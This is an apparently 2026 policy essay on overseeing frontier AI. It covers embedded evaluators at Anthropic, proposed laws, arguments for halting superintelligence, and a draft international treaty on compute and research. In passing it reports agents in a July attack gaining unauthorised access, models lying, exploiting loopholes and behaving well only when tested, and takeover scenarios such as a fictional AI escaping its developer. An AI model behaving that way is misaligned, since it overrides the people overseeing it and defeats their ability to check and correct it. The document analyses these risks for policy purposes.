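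Anthropic pays one of the two partners, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The other partner is METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR raises its own money, including commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026.

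In October six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Employee-like access is supposed to let evaluators watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff. They can therefore notice things a company would leave out of a report. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that METR publishes its findings and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can remove confidential information.

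If METR found that Anthropic was breaking its commitments, it could tell the company, publish its conclusion or quit, but it could not stop a training run. A bank supervisor has much more power over the banks it oversees.

| | METR at Anthropic | US bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's funders | The agency, in some cases through fees that banks must pay |
| What they may see | What Anthropic has agreed to show them | The bank's books and records, by law |
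| To whom they report | The public, after Anthropic's redactions | Their agency, mostly in confidence |
| What they can do about a breach | Publish or leave | Order changes, impose fines, remove executives |
| Who can send them away | Anthropic | Not the bank |

METR discloses more to the public than the bank supervisors do. Inspectors need legal powers, but those who have them don't always use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

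In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says plainly that it is not. METR lacks the authority and staff for the role. It has also acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would probably disqualify it. This is a serious objection, although so few people have the necessary expertise that an inspector with no ties to the industry might not notice much.

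METR's first results after moving in, published on 5 November, show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded in August that automated research posed little catastrophic risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

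The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), revealed a weakness of the arrangement. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR was free to say this, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern because such information can make a race more dangerous. But METR also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgment about it. That is better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

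OpenAI has given outsiders less access. Altman also promised evaluators employee-level access on the day Amodei made his pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but judges that the access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. If both judgments are right, a company can satisfy the Accord while giving evaluators less access than its chief executive promised.

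Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing assumes more advanced science than exists. An accountant can compare a bank's reported assets with its records, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned to do well on the existing tests. Evaluators can already check whether a company delayed a training run or followed its own procedures. They are much less able to certify that a model is safe, which is the judgment a regulator would most want from them.

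### Rules for the next law

On 30 November Amodei proposed making these arrangements compulsory. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
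2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advanced across the whole industry.

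The second principle would do the most to replace trust, because it would let the government act on what the inspectors found. It also goes further than Amodei's proposal in June, which would have let the government block a model's deployment but did not mention stopping its training.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. If a company needs six months to produce a new generation, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time. If AI cut the six months to two weeks, the wait would double that time. A company could never complete more than 26 generations in a year, however fast its systems worked. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is the situation it is meant to prevent. But it does not limit how much capability may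 increase with each generation, and the company can keep using its previous model during the wait. Inspectors would need to see which models were doing the research, so the rule would be hard to enforce without the third principle.

The fifth principle is the vaguest. A law limiting the industry's pace needs a measure of capability, a numerical limit and a penalty, and the outline has none of these yet.

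Sanders and Casar's bill would stop advanced work until a new Cabinet-level department has issued its rules, whereas Amodei's outline would let work continue unless the government finds an unacceptable risk. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so it would remain even if scientists later learned to build it safely. The bill therefore depends much less on inspectors' judgment, which is an advantage if Cotra is right about the science.

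If regulators enforce the ban on superintelligence by testing finished models, they will discover a violation only after someone has built one. To prevent that, they would have to forbid something they can observe earlier, such as training runs above a certain size. The pause in the same bill is easier to check, because large training runs need large data centres.

Five state lawmakers who sponsored the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois wanted something faster than either proposal. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September, asked developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify it. The lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not mean the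 framework to replace legislation.

That is a striking admission from the people who wrote the laws. Their framework would also depend on the companies' goodwill, since the statement proposes no penalty for companies that break the framework. As in the earlier two-company example, a company that worried little about catastrophe could sign, wait for its rival to slow down and then race. A letter from state lawmakers also does not remove the obstacle of competition law.

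### What national rules would still miss

Aviation regulators can focus on checking a plane before it carries passengers, because a plane in a hangar is not very dangerous, but an AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed them. The AI Act has a similar gap, because its duties depend on placing a model on the European market, and a model kept inside the company may never reach it. SB 53 does cover internal use, but the summaries go to a state office and the public does not see them.

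Outsiders can examine unreleased models if companies let them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers provided their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to model launches. But the companies chose to take part, and they decided which private information METR could publish. Amodei's first two principles would make this kind of inspection compulsory.

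Legislation is also slow. SB 53 took effect 15 months after California's governor vetoed its stricter predecessor. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before it starts to apply. Amodei wrote in June that even the new steps he welcomed were "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress". Legislators can partly solve this by creating an agency that can update its tests and thresholds without a new vote. But an agency can abuse broad discretion, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models is a reason to require published standards and a right of appeal. Creating the agency would still require a federal law, which Trump could veto.

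Laws are hardest to enforce against companies based in another country. The European Commission can fine an American developer or shut it out of a valuable market, but it cannot send police into a data centre in Texas. A Chinese developer that earns little in Europe or California has even less reason to obey their rules. If it publishes an open-weight model, no regulator can recall all the copies.

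Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with pressure on China. The United States would block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft and from rivals who train their own systems on the models' outputs. These measures might keep American companies far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken. But they would not let an American inspector see what a Chinese laboratory was training, or give a Chinese inspector any reason to believe that the Americans had slowed down.

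## Why do some conclude that development must stop?

Supporters of a halt believe that even the best available safety methods would fail on a superintelligence, however carefully a company applied them, so they don't think inspections and laws that enforce those methods would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this view most bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that spent years trying to solve alignment before it began campaigning for a halt. They mean the title literally, for any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote that prediction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but argue that a far smaller danger would justify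 stopping.

The argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence may arrive soon.
2. Present methods cannot reliably give it the goals its developers intend.
3. A superintelligence with other goals could permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone.
4. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
5. Companies and national laws will not reliably stop the work in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that misalignment would be fatal, but someone much less sure can still be alarmed. For example, if someone sees a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives in the next few decades, a 50% chance that it is then misaligned, and a 40% chance that this ends in permanent loss of control, the combined chance is 10%. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely. A sceptic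 who puts the same three chances at 10%, 20% and 20% gets 0.4%, or one in 250.

Estimates of the risk from AI are all guesses. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The worry is therefore common in the field, but the estimates may be wrong, since people who are good at building AI may be no better than others at predicting its effects on the world.

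Supporters of a temporary pause can manage with weaker premises.

| | To justify a halt | To justify a temporary pause |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Superintelligence could arrive before anyone knows how to align it | AI is improving faster than researchers and regulators can respond |
| Goals | Present methods are unreliable, and better ones may take decades | Nobody has yet shown that present methods are reliable |
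| Harm | Loss of control could be permanent or fatal | Serious harm is likely, even if it falls far short of extinction |
| Correction | The first big mistake could be the last | Not needed |
| Restraint | Companies and single governments will not stop in time | Companies will not all stop unless someone coordinates them |

They do have to show that a few months or years would be long enough to achieve something.

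### How soon?

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Estimates for such long tasks can be rough. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, one model's estimate of about 12 hours early in 2026 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

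The companies' own figures also show rapid change. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development "led" by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The agents were much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running finished models.

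METR's autumn study inside Anthropic estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. But according to Globaia's summary of the study, AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

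That study transformed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, whose leaders include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

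Their forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders cannot fully check. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave an under 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Other methods in the new forecast give dates between 2027 and mid-2028, but they mostly extend the same recent trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

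*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the best current case against such short timelines. Naam compared benchmark results with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that in September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the task length OpenAI sees in practice and 177 times what Google sees, or about 12 and 9 minutes. Critics have replied that some of the real tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

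The gap matters more for fully automating research than for speeding it up. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a researcher a lot of work if the researcher can quickly spot the failures. Without anyone to correct it, even an agent that is 80% reliable on each task would complete ten in a row only about 11% of the time.

Fully automating AI research might not lead to runaway progress either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that are often conflated: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. After reading METR's findings, Davidson is much more persuaded of the first than the second, which is less certain because experiments need chips as well as ideas. If researchers spent half their time waiting for experiments, AI that made everything else instantaneous would only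 double the pace. If they spent a fifth of their time waiting, the limit would be a fivefold increase. Davidson thinks the speed-up so far rules out a twofold limit, but a higher one could still appear later.

Forecasts made in 2025 generally gave later dates. Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median estimates for AI that could automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. The evidence supports the premise that superintelligence may come soon, but it doesn't justify planning as though it were certain to arrive in 2027.

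### Would it have the intended goals?

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour and cannot write goals into it directly. Several different goals might produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour once the model has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food. Their descendants invented energy-free sweeteners because they had come to want the taste. A model trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing a goal that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

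Scher and colleagues argue that developers have failed at much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit loopholes and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits this pattern. These failures show that training is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that a model has lasting goals of its own, and weaker still that it would harm people to achieve them.

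Amodei pressed that point in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, rejecting the assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He wrote that Anthropic's researchers find them psychologically complex, with humanlike motivations picked up from human writing. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence that wanted both paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, since people would still be in the way. That is a good answer to the claim that models lack a single, narrow goal, but it leaves open whether a trained model would pursue any goal so relentlessly. Present models mostly don't, but OpenAI had trained the model behind most of July's attack to be very persistent, and every developer has commercial reasons to do the same.

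If researchers could read a model's goals from its parameters, much of this argument would be unnecessary. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a dispute over how close they are. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in October that models may be much easier to understand than people thought. For example, a unit in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats turned out to detect a V shape common to both. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Amodei has put the figure at perhaps 3%, according to Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). The fact that two informed estimates differ by a factor of 300 suggests that researchers cannot yet measure how much they understand.

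Another hope is that AI itself will solve alignment. Fortune reports that some researchers expect automated research to produce a breakthrough in safety, while many safety experts fear that alignment would not keep up with other capabilities. Their fear has some basis, because companies can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code, but judging whether an alignment idea is sound takes more discernment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. If that weakness persists, automation could speed up building powerful systems well before it speeds up making them safe.

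Yoshua Bengio takes the danger seriously but doesn't think disaster is nearly certain. In 2023 he put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. If it works, governments could forbid powerful autonomous agents and still keep many of AI's scientific benefits. His approach supports halting one way of building advanced AI, whereas MIRI would halt all progress in general AI capabilities.

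### Could it take control?

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch you off. A capable system could therefore seek power without being hostile to people. Scher and colleagues think it might kill humanity either deliberately, to prevent people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its developer, acquires resources and manipulates people into doing what it cannot do itself.

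Hacking would be an obvious first step for a superintelligence trying to overpower humanity. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. That is alarming, but a government can rebuild its computer systems. Overpowering humanity would require much more than hacking, and nobody can test whether a superintelligence could do it.

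The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it could. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise their work around it. They distinguish a system's capabilities from its power over the world, which depends on what people let it do. They argue that organisations will not hand important decisions to a system that has not proved itself on smaller ones, and that they can restrict its access and monitor it even if its goals are wrong. They would rather make society resilient, so that a failure in one place does limited damage, than try to stop the technology from spreading.

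The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is persuasive for hospitals, courts and most businesses. But AI companies adopt new models almost immediately, often before the public hears of them, and Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Cautious customers and slow purchasing departments cannot hold back a technology that its makers use to build the next version. The July agents also showed that a system may gain access nobody granted.

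Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in MIT Technology Review that the July hack was fundamentally a security failure, and that talk of "rogue models" shifts blame from companies to their products. They are right that OpenAI was responsible, but a company can be negligent precisely because its product is dangerous. Their argument therefore strengthens the case for liability without refuting the case for a halt.

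The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues that self-improving software will not become an all-powerful autonomous system. It also notes that humanity is still here three years after the 2023 letter. That is a fair reply to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but the letter mostly warned about more powerful systems that developers had not yet built.

### Would there be a second chance?

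Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will not work for superintelligence, and compare building it to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. At some point they must rely on those methods with a system that could take over, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be able to fix them.

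The best objection is that progress may be gradual. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, a flaw should cause trouble on a small scale before it can cause a disaster. July's attack was an example, and OpenAI changed its monitoring and training afterwards. Amodei's case for pacing depends on the same idea, because researchers need weaker models to learn from and time to study them.

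This is more reassuring if development is slow. If ten generations of models separate today's systems from a dangerous one, developers would have ten opportunities to find a flaw, but they would have only two if automated research produced the same increase in capability in two large jumps. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also behave well every time. The claim that humanity gets only one attempt therefore seems uncomfortably plausible if AI advances quickly, though too strong if it advances slowly.

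### Why not leave it to companies or national governments?

Companies have weakened their promises to stop development as those promises became relevant, and national laws do not apply to laboratories abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Miotti adds that even a scientist who solved alignment could not stop another company from racing ahead without the solution.

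This premise is a prediction about politics, and the politics of AI changed quickly in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training, and the Congress that meets in January may pass stronger laws. Someone who expects those trends to continue could reasonably prefer pacing development to halting it. A more awkward problem, raised by the Internet Governance Project, is that the distrust that keeps governments from stopping alone may also keep them from stopping together. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed treaty replies that states solved a similar problem when they agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It argues that no state wants a superintelligence that nobody controls, though every state fears falling behind.

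### Reasons that do not depend on losing control

Scher and colleagues note that people may support a halt even if they expect AI to do as it is told. An obedient system could help terrorists make a biological weapon, or tempt a country to strike first by helping it disarm a rival. These risks are strong reasons to restrict dangerous capabilities but weaker reasons to stop all AI development, since governments can also guard laboratories, screen orders for genetic material and limit who may use a model. A halt becomes more attractive if those defences fail, or if companies keep publishing open-weight models that nobody can recall.

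Mass unemployment would probably call for a slower pace and generous support for the people affected, because the damage depends largely on how fast jobs disappear. The Internet Governance Project pointed out in June that American unemployment was only 4.3%. Mass unemployment had therefore not begun, but that rate can't be used to predict what would follow from AI that could do all office work.

AI could also concentrate power in a way that is hard to undo. A company or government that controlled an obedient superintelligence might no longer need the cooperation of workers, soldiers or voters, and better alignment would make this worse because the system would follow its owner's orders more faithfully. A halt would prevent that, but whoever enforced it would gain great power too. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they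 think continuing on the present course is riskier.

The argument from consent starts from the companies' own statements about risk. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Doctors may not enrol people in a dangerous trial without asking them, even if they expect the patients to benefit. By the same reasoning, a company that believes its work might kill everyone has no right to go ahead just because it thinks the gamble is worthwhile. The argument requires only that the risk is serious and that the people exposed to it have not agreed, so it applies to careful companies as much as to reckless ones.

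OpenAI accepts part of this. In a September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), it wrote that whether and how to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". But in the same post it stated a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because societies cannot obtain everyone's consent to every risk. Chemical plants open without each resident's consent, under rules set by governments that residents can vote out. The consent argument therefore supports a halt until there has been a legitimate public decision, which might be to go ahead. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll wanted to wait, but most people who would bear the risk live outside the United States and cannot vote for the officials who would decide.

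## What would an international halt consist of?

The most detailed plan for a halt is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025. It has fifteen articles in treaty language and a commentary that links most of them to older arms-control agreements. A shorter conference version, published in July 2026, has the same limits on training. The drafters offer their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise, and concede that governments still lack the political will to adopt the agreement.

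Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could check a half-trained model for that ability, so the later articles restrict computing power, chips and research, which people can count or observe. The agreement presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

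### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow, attracted by access to chips or pushed by sanctions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make signing difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

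Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, initially consisting of the two leading powers. It acts by consensus, so each has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, who can change the limits immediately in an emergency. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Under Article XIV, the Council can also amend the agreement without the consent of the other members, who may only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. This would allow quick decisions in a fast-changing field, but the rest of the world would have to accept rules that two governments can rewrite. The Council can admit more members, and countries such as India or France would probably make a seat a condition of joining the agreement.

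Under Article XI, a member accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include military force. This process could be effective against a small country. But if the United States or China accused the other, the accused country could veto both the finding and any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

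### What developers could still train

Article IV sorts training runs by their total FLOP. To see what the limits mean, consider a small cluster of 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the agreement uses as its unit of measurement. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% use, the cluster does 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would reach 10²² FLOP in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues less cautiously assume that the chips do less precise arithmetic at twice the speed and 50% use, which gives about one week and two years.

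| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s at 40% use | Time on the authors' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | Up to 18 days | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years | 7 days to 2 years |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over 5 years | Over 2 years |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Banned | Over 6 months | Over 10 weeks |

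Sixteen is also the largest number of H100s, or equivalent chips, that anyone could keep together without registering them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. A small laboratory could train modest models freely but would need years to train one that the ban covers.

The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same cluster about 500 years. The ceiling is at least a hundred times lower than that. The proposal sets it low because nobody can predict from the size of a training run what the model will be able to do, and because the limit needs a margin for better methods.

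For a run between the two main limits, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing, even if the developer were a French company training a medium-sized translation model. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Exceptions could cover driverless cars, medicine and safety evaluations, even above the ceiling. Article XIII lets the Technical Body test permitted models to check whether the limits are still low enough.

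Companies could keep running the models they already had. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can withdraw the open-weight ones from circulation. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop developers from turning an old model into a much stronger one.

This is the most outdated part of the draft. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they thought controlling training was enough because existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people used them, and that this would be more intrusive. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need such controls from the start,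 but the draft barely provides for them.

### Which chips go on the register

Article V requires every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to be in a declared facility. Three eight-chip servers in one building would count, and MIRI notes that 16 chips is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Within 120 days, each member must submit a register of its clusters, with their locations, chip types and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips, but some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely. Members must announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. A broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body has arranged certification of its destruction, because otherwise a government could report chips as scrapped and hide them.

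Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories. Production must stop wherever inspectors cannot track the output, and the Council may cap the number of chips made each year so that no member can stockpile them for a sudden push in AI development. Article VII requires continuous checks on how registered chips are used. If inspectors cannot determine this, the owner must switch the chips off.

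### The ban on research

The most contested clause is Article VIII. It restricts work on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites, which could make the 16-chip rule useless. Under the paper's assumptions, ten unregistered clusters that pooled their work perfectly could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks.

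The Technical Body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. Under Article IX, each country would punish violations, and inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked. The paper argues that this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

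Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on compute would soon fail without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, which the limit would allow. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but within two and a half years the largest cluster allowed without registration would have to shrink from 16 chips to one. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

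The estimate may overstate progress under a halt, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, which the ceiling would already prevent. But even much slower progress would gradually weaken the limits over a halt lasting decades, which the authors think governments should prepare for.

A ban on teaching and publishing restricts speech as well as technology. The proposal's main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Courts never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The proposal also cites the export rules that treated cryptography as a military technology until 1996. That example weakens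 the case for a ban, because cryptography now protects ordinary payments and messages, and the rules held back its wider use. AI has even more civilian uses, and the proposal estimates that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of it.

Vague wording makes the problem worse. A cheaper way to train a medical model may also work for a general one, and the article forbids methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities without defining "significantly". Researchers could ask the officials for a ruling and report accidental discoveries through a secure channel. But many universities would probably still abandon whole subjects to be safe, especially since the penalties could be severe. A footnote suggests that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

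The ban could also stop some of the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, grew partly out of safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Under the agreement, a new method of that kind would need official approval before anyone could try it in a training run above 10²² FLOP. Some critics who also fear superintelligence object that researchers learn more from capable models and can use them as assistants. They would prefer to keep building up to the strongest systems that people can confidently control, and then use those systems for alignment research.

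Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level systems may be neither aligned nor controllable. A system strong enough to solve the hard problems might already be dangerous, and a weaker one might fail to solve them. Their answer is stronger now than when they wrote it, because a halt would leave researchers with the models of 2026, which misbehave in ways worth studying and can do a good deal of research. Amodei's complaint about the weak models of 2023 doesn't apply to them.

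The case for restricting some research is convincing, because a fixed compute limit would otherwise become ineffective. It is strongest for research on distributed training, which would directly defeat the inspections, and much weaker for restricting all research on efficiency. The authors suggest that countries could begin by restricting publication and funding. A short published list of forbidden topics, with a right of appeal to someone outside the Technical Body, would damage science less than the open-ended wording of Article VIII.

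### States that stay outside

A country that did not join would have no duties under the agreement, but members would try to deny it the means to build superintelligence. They would block almost all sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to it. MIRI argues in a post on states outside the agreement that the country's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members could also ban imports of its AI services so that its companies would not profit from avoiding the rules. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring.

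The research ban would apply to people as well as places, so a scientist from a member country could not legally advise a banned project elsewhere and might risk arrest for moving abroad to work on one. MIRI also wants to fund safer work for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for an outside government to hire. If pressure failed, Article XII would let members sabotage or attack facilities in any country, whether or not it had signed the agreement.

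This plan depends on the main chipmaking countries joining. If China or the United States stayed out, it would keep its own chip industry and leading AI developers, and the coalition would be trying to contain a great power.

### Reaching the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe a possible path, which they present as an illustration rather than a recommendation:

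1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking its AI chips.
2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, while other countries begin to make commitments.
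4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments direct money and talent towards alignment and towards problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence using the solutions found during the halt.

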